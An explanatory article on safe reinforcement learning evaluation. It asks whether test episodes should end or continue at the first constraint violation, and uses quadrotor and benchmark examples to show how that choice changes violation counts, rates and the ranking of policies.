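# Ending or continuing an episode at the first constraint violation in safe reinforcement learning evaluation

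## Safety filters, constraints and the ways an episode can end

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a score and adjusts its behaviour to raise that score. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits that the program should respect, such as a maximum speed for a vehicle or a minimum distance between a robot and people. Researchers often train such a program behind a protective mechanism that overrides dangerous actions, then switch the mechanism off and test whether the program behaves safely by itself. When the program breaks a limit during a test, the tester can end the run there or let it continue to its normal end. This choice affects how many violations the tester counts and how much of the task the tester sees. A similar choice in training affects what the program learns.

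### Reward, cost and the constrained problem

The agent is the learning program. At each time step it observes the state of its surroundings, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns observations into actions. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end. Its horizon is the maximum number of steps it may last, and its return is the sum of its rewards.

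In *Safety Filtering While Training*, a typical case, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained a simulated quadrotor drone to fly a figure of eight in five seconds. The controller acted 50 times a second, so the horizon was 250 steps, and each step earned up to one point for closeness to the reference path. The drone had to stay within a region 5% smaller than the path. A drone that followed the path perfectly would therefore have earned all 250 points but left the permitted region at the path's extremes.

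A constraint violation is a time step at which the system's state or action breaks a stated limit. The simplest way to discourage violations is to subtract a penalty from the reward for each one. Ray, Achiam and Amodei argue in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that nobody can work out in advance which penalty corresponds to a given safety requirement. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. The quadrotor results are consistent with this. With no filter and no penalty, 82.8% of training steps broke a limit. A penalty of 0.1 per violation reduced this to 67.0%, a penalty of 1 reduced it only to 74.5%, and training did not converge with penalties above 1.

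The alternative is to keep a second number, the cost, apart from the reward. It is usually 1 at a violation and 0 otherwise. The constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, is the standard formal problem built on this separation. (A Markov decision process is a model in which the next state depends only on the present state and action.) Leaving out the discounting of later steps, a CMDP asks for the policy that

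maximises E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_H] subject to E[c₀ + c₁ + … + c_H] ≤ d,

where r and c are the reward and cost at each step, H is the last step, E is the average over episodes, and d is a limit that the designer chooses. A CMDP can carry several costs, each with its own limit.

The limit d applies to the average cost per episode, so policies with very different patterns of violations can satisfy it. Suppose d is 5. One drone spends five steps above its ceiling in every episode. Another flies nine episodes without a violation and spends 50 steps above the ceiling in the tenth. Both average 5 steps per episode, so both satisfy the constraint. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Wachi, Shen and Sui, compares this expected-cost problem with stricter ones. A chance constraint caps the share of episodes that contain any violation, which is 100% for the first drone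 and 10% for the second. A stricter formulation requires the drone to stay within its ceiling at every step with probability 1, and both drones fail it.

The same survey connects the formulations with an inequality showing that the probability of a violation in an episode is at most the expected number of violating steps. A budget of 0.05 steps per episode therefore guarantees that at most 5% of episodes contain a violation, while a budget of 5 allows a violation in every episode. The difference matters when deciding whether to stop a test early. One violation is enough to fail a policy under a rule that must never be broken, but under a budget it only adds to the count, and the verdict depends on what happens afterwards.

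### How a safety filter works

A safety filter replaces an agent's unsafe action with a safe one before the system carries it out. For example, a quadrotor that must stay between one and two metres above the floor might be at 1.8 metres and climbing at 1.9 metres per second when the policy proposes a thrust of 1.2 times the craft's weight.

The craft is still 20 centimetres below its upper limit, but the filter also checks whether it could stop in time after the proposed thrust. One fiftieth of a second at that thrust would leave the craft climbing at about 1.94 metres per second. Even with the rotors then switched off, it would rise to 2.03 metres before gravity stopped it (ignoring air resistance), which is above the limit. The filter therefore rejects the proposal, finds the nearest thrust that would still let the craft stop in time, about 0.43 times its weight, and sends that to the rotors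 instead. If the original proposal had left room to stop, the filter would have passed it through unchanged. The policy proposes a new thrust at the next step.

The example shows why a filter has to guard a smaller region than the permitted one. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) call this smaller region the control invariant safe set in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. It contains the states from which some action can still keep the system within its limits. A craft outside that set can be within its limits now but certain to violate them later. Pizarro Bejarano's filter checks for this by planning 20 steps ahead with a model of the drone. It accepts a thrust only if a safe path leads from it to a set of states where a backup controller can hold the drone indefinitely.

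*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sorts filters by how they handle unsafe actions. Action replacement substitutes a safe action that may be unrelated to the proposal; for the quadrotor, it might cut the rotors. Action projection picks the safe action closest to the proposal, as in the example. Action masking removes every unsafe thrust from the options before the policy chooses. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) implements an action mask, calculated before training from the risk of each state-action pair, with a risk threshold that the designer sets. The literature also calls these mechanisms shields, safety guides or run time assurance.

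A filter's reliability depends on its model. Krasowski and colleagues reserve the term "provably safe" for methods whose model covers everything the real system might do, including disturbances. Practical filters often fall slightly short of this standard. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues softened the limits in their filter so that its calculation would always have a solution, and 0.22% of filtered training steps still violated a constraint.

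### Why researchers take the filter away

A record free of violations with the filter on reflects both the policy and the filter. For the quadrotor at 1.8 metres, the filter changes proposed thrusts of 0.5, 1.2 and 2 times its weight to 0.43. All three proposals lead to the same next state and reward, so the agent cannot learn from experience that the largest is worse. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing. A policy can therefore finish training with no recorded violations but a strong tendency to fly towards the ceiling. The filter also keeps the quadrotor out of the states near the limit, where an unfiltered policy would most need practice.

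Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, separated these two effects. They trained teams of three simulated robots with a filter, then ran them without it among four obstacles. Policies trained with soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm, collided in 98.3% of episodes. Switching to an algorithm that learns only from the actions actually carried out, which removes the aliasing, reduced this to 8.0%. The rate fell to zero when they also trained the policy to imitate the filter's outputs in artificial near-collision states.

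Filter-off evaluation runs a trained policy with its safety filter removed. Hamilton and colleagues tested every agent with and without the filter, and considered an agent dependent on it if return and success dropped significantly without it. They found that agents sometimes became dependent, and which ones did varied with the random seed used in training. Penalizing an agent for each correction can reduce this dependence, but in Pizarro Bejarano's simulations every policy violated the constraints without the filter, including those trained with the penalty.

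Some researchers see no reason to remove the filter. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) gives a proof that an agent trained and deployed with a suitable filter loses no performance in the long run. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) makes the filter a permanent part of the design, so that the policy learns to avoid triggering overrides. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also advise leaving the filter on. If a system will always run with its filter, testing it without the filter measures a configuration that nobody intends to use.

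Not every system can run a safety filter. In Gadipudi's robot teams, a central computer has to know every robot's state and proposed action, and for 20 robots the calculation takes 16.9 milliseconds, a third of the time available for each control step. *CBF-RL* (2025) also aims for policies that run without a filter, and adds a safety term to the reward during training to achieve this. Even when a system keeps its filter, an engineer can test with the filter off to see how much of the observed safety would be lost if it failed.

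### Termination, truncation and continuation

With the filter off, violations happen, and the test software has to handle them. OpenAI Gym, for years the most widely used interface for reinforcement learning, reported the end of an episode with a single true-or-false signal called "done". Its successor, Gymnasium, splits that signal into termination and truncation. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) defines termination as an ending that depends on the state reached, typically success or failure at the task, and truncation as an ending imposed because time ran out, when the episode could otherwise have continued. Newer libraries such as *Jaxnasium* (2026) return the same two signals.

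The distinction matters because most learning algorithms estimate each state's value, meaning the reward still to come from it. After a termination that value is zero, because no more reward can follow, whereas after a truncation the algorithm should use its estimate for the last state. Suppose the final step earns 1 point and leads to a state with an estimated value of 80, and the algorithm discounts future reward by a factor of 0.99. The step is then worth 80.2 if the software reports a truncation and 1 if it reports a termination.

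In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues trained a simulated hopping robot with the time limit treated as a real ending and the remaining time given as an input. It learned to throw itself forward and fall as time ran out. A robot trained in episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps when they treated the limit as an interruption instead.

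A constraint violation can be treated as either a termination or a truncation. *Gymnasium*'s definition would make any ending at a height limit a termination, since it depends on the state. Yet the Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits*, part of the same library's documentation, lists a robot going out of bounds as an example of truncation and a robot falling down as an example of termination. Two programmers who each followed one of these texts could therefore code the quadrotor's exit from its height band in opposite ways. Their agents would then learn from opposite assumptions about whether any reward can follow the exit.

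In continuation, the episode runs to its normal end after a violation, and the software records what follows. Both signals stay false at the violation, as they do at a safe step, so the violation appears only if someone logs the cost. The old "done" signal was even less informative, because true could mean a crash, a finished task or an expired time limit, and false did not distinguish a safe step from one where the drone was a metre too high. In Gadipudi's results, the policies that collided in 98.3% of episodes also brought every robot to its goal, which could hardly have happened if the episodes had ended on contact.

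Whether an episode ends at the first violation can be set separately for training and testing. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues let training episodes continue past violations because ending them early kept the unfiltered agents from converging, but agents trained this way can still be tested with episodes that end at the first violation. A designer can also end each training episode at the first violation (termination on violation, formalized as the early-terminated MDP) and still let test episodes continue.

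Published reasons for ending an episode at a violation sometimes mix training with measurement. Hamilton and colleagues ended each pendulum-balancing episode as soon as the pendulum tipped past its limit. They explain that the agent would otherwise also have had to learn to swing the pendulum back up, which is a reason about training. They add that any run shorter than 200 steps then indicates a violation. This second reason is about measurement, and logging a cost would identify violations equally well.

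They also separate violations from which a system can recover, such as exceeding a speed limit, from those it cannot, such as a crash. They argue that a run should end at a crash, even though a simulator may let the wrecked vehicle drive on. Exceeding a height limit can be either kind of violation. If the quadrotor is put back at 1.8 metres without its filter, the rotors now deliver the thrust the policy asks for, 1.2 times the craft's weight. A tenth of a second later the drone passes the two-metre limit, with perhaps half of its 250 steps left. It may sink back within the second or keep climbing until it hits the roof, so it is unclear whether the test should stop when the drone crosses the limit.

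## How benchmarks and published studies end their episodes

A benchmark is a shared set of simulated tasks on which researchers compare their methods. Its code sets some of the events that end an episode, such as a fall or a time limit, and determines where a violation appears in the data. Researchers can add other ending conditions, so episodes may end at different points in two papers that use the same simulated quadrotor.

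### Endings in the benchmark software

Several of the quadrotor experiments below use *safe-control-gym*, a benchmark by Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021). It simulates a cart that balances a pole, a quadrotor that moves only up and down, and a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. A user writes each constraint as a function that must stay at or below zero at every step. For a ceiling of 1.5 metres, the function is the height minus 1.5, so a height of 1.7 metres gives 0.2, a violation. The software calculates this value at each step and returns it in "info", a container for extra data that comes with the observation, the reward and the end-of-episode signal. Recording a violation is therefore separate from ending the episode.

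The classic cart-pole task in the same benchmark also has an angle limit. The controller earns one point for each step on which the pole stays upright, and the episode ends when the pole passes the limit or time runs out, so the total reward equals the number of steps survived. This limit is part of the task, but a tester can also place a constraint on the same angle. If the constraint equals the task limit, the first violation always ends the episode, but if it is half the task limit, the pole can violate it for many steps, and even recover, before the episode ends. The choice of these two values can therefore determine whether an episode continues after a violation, even if nobody thinks of it as a test rule.

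Neither the paper nor the project's README, as reproduced on OpenI, describes a setting that ends an episode at any constraint violation. A researcher who wants that rule has to look for it in the code or add it. In their safety comparison, Yuan and colleagues plot the fraction of time that cart-pole controllers spend in violation against the amount of training data. By this measure, a controller that breaks a limit briefly scores differently from one that stays outside it. That difference mostly disappears if every run stops at the first violation.

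A drone-racing competition built on this benchmark used a stricter score. Dynamic Systems Lab's *IROS 2022 Safe Robot Learning Competition* page calls a flight unsuccessful if the drone hits an obstacle and unsafe if it violates a constraint, for example by leaving the track. According to Ecosyste.ms' *IROS 2022 Safe Robot Learning Competition*, a copy of the organisers' README, only runs with no collisions and no violations count as completed. A flight can therefore no longer count as completed after its first violation, and the organisers could stop the drone there without changing its safety score. Stopping could still affect later flights, because controllers could learn between episodes and might have learned something useful from the rest of an early flight. Contestants chose how many episodes to fly, and one of the two rankings used only the last episode.

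Safety Gym, which Ray and colleagues presented with their argument for separate costs, has 18 main tasks in which a simulated robot works among obstacles. Some obstacles are solid, while others, called hazards, are marked areas that the robot can drive through at a cost. The software reports the total cost and the cost of each type of obstacle in "info", according to the copy of the README on Ecosyste.ms. Ray and colleagues recommend three measures: how well the final policy does the task, how well it satisfies the constraints, and the cost rate, which is the average cost over the whole of training. They want the cost rate to cover everything the agent did, because a test after training would miss any harm done while it was learning.

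Safety-Gymnasium, a later library, returns the cost as a separate value alongside the termination and truncation signals, instead of inside "info". This makes the cost harder to overlook, but the testing software can still lose information about the violation. OmniSafe, a collection of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, automatically restarts a Safety-Gymnasium task when an episode terminates, and the observation it returns at that step is the first one of the next episode. If a tester ends each run at the first violation and reads the robot's position from that observation, they will log the new starting position instead of the place where the robot broke the limit. OmniSafe also has versions of two standard algorithms that end training episodes early, according to the copy of its README on Ecosyste.ms, so the stopping rule can come from the learning algorithm as well as from the benchmark.

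In MetaDrive, a driving simulator, some failures end the episode. MetaDrive's *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information* lists arriving at the destination and driving off the road as endings. The simulator returns the cost in "info" at each step, but a car that leaves the road cannot add to its cost afterwards because the episode has ended. *Bullet-Safety-Gym*, a suite of tasks for the Bullet physics engine, can also measure violations during training, but its accompanying report does not cover that use.

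### Two studies of the same quadrotor

Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, trained the safe-control-gym quadrotor to follow a circle while staying between heights of 0.5 and 1.5 metres. The circle has a radius of one metre and is centred one metre above the ground. The target moves along the circle's 360 points, one per step. A quadrotor that followed the circle perfectly would spend about two thirds of the flight outside the permitted band, so the agent has to give up some reward to stay safe.

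Their method estimates the worst violation that will follow from each state and trains the policy to keep that value at or below zero. They chose this over limiting the average cost because a single violation can cause a crash.

Even so, they did not end an episode at the first violation. A training episode ended after 360 steps, or when the craft left a much larger region that extended two metres to either side and three metres up or down. The craft could therefore climb 1.5 metres above its 1.5-metre ceiling before the episode ended. Each training episode began at a random height between 0.25 and 1.75 metres, so about a third started outside the permitted band and would have ended immediately if violations ended episodes.

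The study tested the craft from four fixed starting positions where it could stay safe by hovering. It reported the average return and a violation rate, which is the number of violating steps divided by T. The study's algorithm, Reachable Actor Critic (RAC), had a violation rate of zero and tracked the circle closely within the band. An algorithm that limited the expected cost and another that subtracted a penalty from the reward both earned higher returns, but with many violations. Their returns include reward earned outside the band, which a test that stopped when the craft reached the ceiling would not have recorded.

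Yu, Zou and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Uncertainty-Aware Reachability Certificate*, used the same craft, height limits and 360-step horizon. Their algorithm, DRPO, learns a model of how the craft moves and uses it to estimate a range of possible future violations. If the upper end of that range is above zero, a backup policy called the shield takes over. They state that they ended each training episode at the first violation but let test episodes continue.

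They then reported two sums of the same cost signal, one over a test episode and one over all of training. Each training episode stopped at its first violation and could add at most 1 to the training total, so that total counts failed episodes. The test total counts violating steps, so one long excursion above the ceiling could add a hundred, and a total of five may mean that the craft was slightly too high for about a tenth of a second.

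In another experiment, Yu, Zou and colleagues switched the shield off and let training episodes continue after violations. They wanted reward and safety to conflict, which happens less when the agent also loses the rest of its reward after a violation. They also counted unsafe trajectories instead of violations. When episodes end at the first violation, these counts are the same, so both totals give the number of episodes with at least one violation. If they had kept counting violating steps, the total could have risen just because the episodes were longer.

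The second study also used RAC, the algorithm from the first, as one of its comparisons. RAC's training episodes continued after violations in the first study but ended at them in the second. The two sets of RAC results therefore come from different training conditions, even though the craft has the same height limits in both. DRPO was tested with its shield on. When the estimate rated the policy's action as unsafe, the software searched for a safe blend of that action and the shield's. The near-perfect test record thus reflects the policy and shield together, not the policy alone.

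| Benchmark or study | Where a violation appears | What ends an episode |
|---|---|---|
| safe-control-gym, classic cart-pole | Constraint values in "info" | The pole passes an angle limit, or time runs out |
| safe-control-gym quadrotor, Yu, Ma and colleagues | Cost at each step | The craft leaves a region wider than its height band, or 360 steps pass |
| safe-control-gym quadrotor, Yu, Zou and colleagues | Cost at each step | In training, the first violation or 360 steps; in tests, a violation does not end the episode |
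| Safety Gym, Yu, Zou and colleagues | Cost at each step | The same rules with 1,000 steps; reaching the goal starts a new layout |
| Safety-Gymnasium | Cost as a separate value | A termination or truncation signal, separate from the cost |
| MetaDrive | Cost in "info" | Arrival or driving off the road, among other conditions |

### Dividing by actual or maximum length

The violation rate of an episode that ends early can be calculated over the number of steps it lasted or the number it could have lasted. The formula given by Yu, Ma and colleagues divides by T, which they define as the maximum length of 360 steps. The choice makes no difference if every test episode lasts 360 steps, but if the craft can end an episode early by leaving the larger region, the choice can change which policy looks safer.

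Suppose one craft follows the circle perfectly. It breaks the height limits on 238 of 360 steps, a rate of 66%. Another craft is safe for 31 steps, then crosses the ceiling and keeps climbing at 1.5 centimetres a step. It leaves the larger region after 100 violating steps, and the episode ends after 131 steps in total. Dividing its violations by the actual episode length gives a rate of 76%, worse than the first craft's. Dividing them by the maximum length of 360 gives 28%, less than half the first craft's rate, because the 229 steps it never flew are counted as safe.

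Dividing the number of violating steps by the episode's actual length also causes a problem when episodes end at the first violation. Every failed episode then contains exactly one violating step, so its rate depends only on how long the craft lasted, and a craft that fails after 300 steps gets a lower rate than one that fails after 30.

Ray and colleagues recommend a cost rate averaged over all training steps, so its denominator is the number of steps actually taken. Yu, Zou and colleagues report their test result as a count, with no denominator. A reader could divide it by 360 to compare it with the rate in the earlier study, if every test episode ran to the end. Yuan and colleagues report a fraction of time, which suggests that they divide by the time actually simulated, but they do not say so explicitly. Ending an episode early also gives a policy fewer chances to violate a constraint,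 and changing the denominator does not restore the missing steps.

### What each published measure requires

The perfect flight around the circle can also show how the stopping rule affects other measures. The craft starts level with the circle's centre and flies upwards. Its first 31 recorded positions are safe, and the next is 1.5 centimetres above the upper limit. If the episode continues, the craft breaks the upper limit for 119 steps in a row, and later the lower limit for another 119.

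| Measure | With continuation | With termination on violation |
|---|---|---|
| Violation count | 238 | 1 |
| Violating share of steps flown | 66% | 3.1% |
| Violating share of the 360-step maximum | 66% | 0.3% |
| Violation-free episode | No | No |
| Largest violation | 50 cm | 1.5 cm |
| Longest unbroken violation | 119 steps | 1 step |
| Safe steps before the first violation | 31 | 31 |
| Episode length | 360 | 32 |

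The share of episodes without a violation is the same whether the test ends an episode at the first violation or continues it, because the policy behaves identically up to that point. The drone competition's scoring is a measure of this kind, and it gives the same result to a drone that rises a centimetre too high and one that rises half a metre too high.

Testers can also measure reward earned before the first violation when episodes stop early. Researchers use this measure in a benchmark for constraint inference, the task of working out unstated limits from demonstrations of good behaviour. It gives a policy no credit for reward collected after breaking a limit, such as the high returns of the unsafe policies in Yu, Ma and colleagues' experiment. If episodes continue after a violation, the software must mark the step of the first one so that the tester can exclude later reward.

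This measure can mislead when rewards are negative. In the safe-control-gym tracking task, the reward is the negative of the tracking error. Suppose two craft track equally poorly and each lose one point per step. One breaks a limit after 31 steps and scores −31, while the other stays safe for all 360 steps and scores −360, so the craft that broke the limit gets the better score. To avoid this, a tester would have to add a constant to each step's reward or also report the number of safe steps.

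Violation counts show how long a policy stays outside its limits only if episodes continue after a violation. If episodes end at the first violation, the average count per episode equals the share of episodes that contain one. A cost rate can be calculated under either rule, but its value depends on the rule as well as the policy, so the cost rates of two methods are comparable only if both used the same rule.

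Measuring the largest violation also requires the rest of the episode, because the first recorded breach is usually small. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the minimum value of a safety function in each episode. The function is negative during a violation, so a minimum of −0.5 means a deeper breach than −0.01. In an episode without violations, a small positive minimum shows that the craft came close to the limit. Yu, Ma and colleagues give violations positive values, so the corresponding number in their work is a maximum.

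OmniSafe's *Case Study* uses the largest violation as a sign of how unstable an algorithm is during training. Its plots of rewards and costs leave out data points more than three standard deviations from the mean. This makes the plots easier to read, but the largest violation must come from the unfiltered data, because the filter could remove the episode that contains it.

Expected maximum consecutive cost steps is the longest unbroken series of violating steps in an episode, averaged over episodes. It distinguishes a craft that spends 119 steps in a row above its ceiling from one that crosses it 119 times for one step each. Both have the same violation count, but a long excursion may be much more dangerous if, for example, a motor heats up while it runs above its limit. If the episode ends at the first violation, the series can never be longer than one step.

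Episode length is informative about safety only if failure ends the episode. Otherwise, safe and unsafe policies both run for the maximum number of steps. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Chance-constrained Model Predictive Control* (2021), a quadrotor study, an episode ends if the craft hits the ground or tilts by more than 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees). A policy trained with a safety filter averaged the maximum 250 steps even after the researchers removed the filter. This is good evidence that the craft neither crashed nor tilted too far in those tests, but episode length would not reveal violations of limits that do not end an episode.

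### When the test rule is missing

Recent papers can report several safety measures without stating whether a violation ends a test episode. One example is *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*. Its evaluation section specifies ten test episodes after every 5,000 training steps, with three random seeds. It defines the violation rate as the fraction of steps on which the safety function is negative. It also defines the shares of steps on which the filter changed the action and on which it had to relax its own constraints.

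In the paper's tests on two quadrotor tasks, holding a position and following a path, the new method had the same violation rate of 0.004, but its average cost was 1.3 on the first task and 32.3 on the second. If the cost were the number of violating steps per episode, episodes would last about 325 steps on the first task and about 8,000 on the second. The cost probably measures something else, such as the size of the violations, but readers cannot calculate the number of violating steps from the rate without knowing the episode length.

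Other recent work includes more information about how episodes end. For example, Gadipudi and colleagues' arrival rates show that their runs continued after a collision, which the collision rates alone would not have shown.

The four quadrotor studies in this section differ in how they report the rule for ending test episodes. Yu, Zou and colleagues state that a violation ends a training episode but not a test. Yu, Ma and colleagues give their ending rule in the description of training and do not repeat it for tests. The 2021 study gives one rule for the task without distinguishing training from testing, and the 2026 paper's evaluation section gives no ending rule. How often papers across the field omit the test rule is unknown.

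A paper could remove most of the ambiguity by reporting the average length of its test episodes beside the violation rate. Suppose a policy violates the constraint on 2% of all steps flown, and episodes can last at most 360 steps. An average length of 360 means that every episode ran to the end, with an average of about seven violating steps. An average length of 50 means that episodes averaged one violating step, as would happen if every episode ended at its first violation.

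## What stopping does to the count and the exposure

If a trained policy runs with its filter off and does not learn during the test, the rule for ending an episode does not affect what the policy does up to the first violation. The rule only determines how much of the later behaviour the tester records, and elementary probability is enough to calculate the difference between stopping and continuing.

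### Hazard, survival and episode length

Let T be the step of the first violation in an episode and H the horizon, for example the 250 steps of the quadrotor's figure of eight. The hazard h(t) is the probability of a first violation at step t, if none has occurred before it. The survival probability S(t) is the probability that the first t steps are all free of violations. A policy survives t steps only by getting through each of them in turn, so

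S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)).

The first-violation probability is 1 − S(H). If the hazard is 1% at every step, S(250) is 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 8%, so about 92% of 250-step episodes contain a violation.

Under termination, an episode lasts until step T or step H, whichever comes first. The policy gets to take step t + 1 only if its first t steps were clean, which has probability S(t). Adding these probabilities gives the mean episode length:

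E[length] = S(0) + S(1) + … + S(H − 1), where S(0) = 1.

If the hazard is h at every step, the mean episode length is (1 − S(H)) / h. This is also the average exposure, the number of steps on which the policy could commit a first violation.

An episode that stops at its first violation contains at most one violating step, so the mean violation count under termination equals the probability of a violation within H steps, 1 − S(H). The inequality that Wachi and colleagues use to link the count to this probability therefore becomes an equality. Under continuation, the mean count is the sum of the policy's probabilities of violation at each of the H steps.

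Some researchers assign a cost only when an episode ends in failure. In *SafeExplorer* (2026), the cost is 1 when an episode ends because the simulated robot reaches an unhealthy state, such as a fall, and 0 otherwise, including when time runs out. Ignoring discounting, the cost limit of 0.05 means that at most 5% of episodes may end in failure.

The cap can also be higher than one. If an episode ends when its total cost reaches a budget of 25, no episode can record more than 25 violating steps. Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *OmniSafe*, report costs of exactly 25.00 for algorithms that end episodes this way with a budget of 25. An average can equal the cap only if every episode reached it. The figure would be the same whether the policy would otherwise have committed exactly 25 violations, 26 or 900.

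### Two policies that change places

Suppose two policies each run for up to 250 steps per episode. Policy A has an independent 1% chance of violating its limit on each step, as when a drone rises above its ceiling for a fiftieth of a second and drops back. Policy B has a 0.2% chance per step until its first violation, after which it stays outside the limit until the episode ends.

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
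|---|---|---|
| Episodes with a violation (either rule) | 92% | 39% |
| Mean count, termination | 0.92 | 0.39 |
| Mean episode length, termination | 92 steps | 197 steps |
| Violations per observed step, termination | 1% | 0.2% |
| Mean count, continuation | 2.5 | 53.5 |
| Violations per observed step, continuation | 1% | 21% |
| Mean count in the worst tenth of episodes, continuation | 5.6 | 225 |

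When episodes end at the first violation, A fails more than twice as often as B, but when they continue, B spends over 20 times as many steps in violation as A. Both results are correct. The mean count under continuation is the share of episodes with a violation multiplied by the average number of violating steps in those episodes, which is 0.92 × 2.7 for A and 0.39 × 136 for B. Termination replaces that average with 1 for every policy, so the ranking reverses when the policy with the smaller share of violating episodes has enough extra violating steps in each to outweigh its lower share.

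Which ranking is useful depends on the harm. If touching the ceiling breaks a rotor, A is the worse policy, because it will break a rotor in 92% of flights. If the ceiling marks the start of someone else's airspace and the danger grows with time spent there, B is much worse, because its average excursion lasts 2.7 seconds of a five-second flight.

Ending an episode at the first violation makes it impossible to measure recovery. Suppose a third policy has B's hazard of 0.2% but, after a violation, returns to its permitted region with a fixed probability at each step. If an average excursion lasts about five steps, the policy's mean violation count under continuation is about 2.5, the same as A's, compared with 53.5 for B. Under termination, it would get the same results as B, with violations in 39% of episodes and a mean episode length of 197 steps, so the test would not show that it recovers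 better.

The bottom row of the table uses a measure from *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026), the average cost of the worst 10% of test episodes. On a task where a simulated robot pushes an object among hazards, one of their policies had a mean cost of 20, within the budget of 25, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 204. Their plots of cost within an episode show that in the highest-cost navigation episodes, violations accumulated over large parts of the run, which is closer to B than to A. These measurements require episodes to continue after the first violation. Under termination, the worst tenth of episodes averages exactly 1 for any policy that fails in at least a tenth of them.

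### Counting per step of exposure

Termination also gives the less safe policy, A, fewer steps. It flies 92 on average and B flies 197, so the counts in the table cover different numbers of steps. Dividing total violations by total steps flown corrects for this if the hazard is constant. A averages 0.92 violations in 92 steps, or 1% per step, and B averages 0.39 in 197, or 0.2%, which match their original hazards. This rate measures how often violations start, and for B it is far below the 21% of steps spent in violation when episodes continue.

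In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) give an example of short episodes making an algorithm look safer than it was. They compared several algorithms during training on simulated tasks, one of which, a hopping robot with a speed limit, allowed episodes to end early. In the first third of training, the algorithm TRPO-Lag had a lower average cost per episode than SAC-LB, but its episodes were also much shorter. Eckel and colleagues call such low costs deceptive and prefer to measure the longest unbroken series of violating steps as a share of the episode's length. In the worst batches of episodes, this share was higher for TRPO-Lag (0.85) than for SAC-LB (0.76).

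That gap is modest, comes from three training runs per algorithm, and covers only early training. Over all of training, TRPO-Lag violated the limit on 17% of steps and SAC-LB on 73%.

The opposite distortion appears when a safety mechanism keeps episodes going. In *MetaAct*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on language models in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulator of science experiments in which one wrong choice of object can end the episode. Without enforced rules, the agents took 220 actions in 20 episodes, because they often made a wrong choice that ended the episode within a step or two. Agents with a guard that blocked rule-breaking actions took 625 actions and so had many more chances to break a rule. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the share of episodes with a violation as their main measure. On a second task, simulated shopping with a limit of 15 steps, all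 the agents took similar numbers of actions (579 to 744), and the share of episodes with a violation led to the same conclusion as the share of actions that broke a rule.

Violation counts from different tasks are also not directly comparable, because tasks can have different rules for ending an episode. In *CAPSULE* (2026), every algorithm committed many more violations on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, than on the other robots. The HalfCheetah simulation does not end an episode when the robot topples or exceeds its speed limit, whereas unsafe behaviour by the Walker robot often ends the episode early. The higher counts may mostly reflect this difference, rather than HalfCheetah being harder to keep safe.

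### Dangers late in the episode

The examples so far have assumed that every step is equally dangerous. Suppose instead that a drone flies a course with two gates. It clips the first with probability 60% and the second, independently, with probability 90%. Clipping a gate is a violation, but the drone can fly on. If episodes continue after a violation, a tester records a failure at the first gate in 60% of episodes and at the second in 90%. If episodes end at the first violation, the drone reaches the second gate only in the 40% of episodes in which it cleared the first. It clips the second gate in 90% of those, so the tester records a failure there in 36% of all episodes.

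The second gate then looks easier than the first, although it is harder, and an engineer who reads the log would start work on the wrong gate. If the drone learned to clear the first gate every time, recorded failures at the second would rise from 36% to 90%, even though the drone flew no differently there.

A tester can correct this by dividing the failures at each gate by the number of flights that reached it. Here that is 36 out of 40, or 90%. The correction depends on failures at the two gates being independent. Suppose wind is strong in 60% of flights, and the drone clips both gates in all of them. In the calm flights it always clears the first gate and clips the second with probability 75%. The overall rates are still 60% and 90%. But only the calm flights get past the first gate, so a terminated test gives a corrected rate of 75% at the second gate, and more testing under the same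 rule will not bring it closer to 90%.

The danger normally varies over the course of an episode. In *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) released a set of simulated robots with optional safety constraints and plotted the average number of violations at each point in an episode. In the cart-pole swing-up task, a cart has to swing a hanging pole upright and then balance it. Violations of the limits on the cart's position and acceleration and on the pole were more common while the cart was swinging back and forth. The learning algorithm ignored the constraints in this experiment, so the pattern reflects the task more than any attempt to be safe.

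One constraint in that task limits how fast the pole may rotate when it is nearly upright, so a controller cannot violate it until it has swung the pole up. If an episode ended at the first excessive acceleration during the swing, the count for the rotation constraint would be zero only because the pole never got near upright, and the tester would have no data on whether the controller balances the pole gently.

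Danger that varies over an episode also distorts the count per observed step. Suppose one policy has a 2% chance of a violation on each of the first 125 steps and a 0.2% chance on each of the last 125, and another policy has the two halves swapped. Violations are independent, as for policy A. Under continuation, both policies average 2.75 violating steps per episode, and both have a violation in 94% of episodes. Under termination, the first policy's episodes last 55 steps on average and the second's last 147. Violations per observed step are then 1.7% for the first and 0.64% for the second, although the true average over the whole episode is 1.1% for both. The terminated test takes most of its data from the early steps, so it overstates the danger when the riskier steps come first and understates it when they come last.

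### One continued run yields both scores

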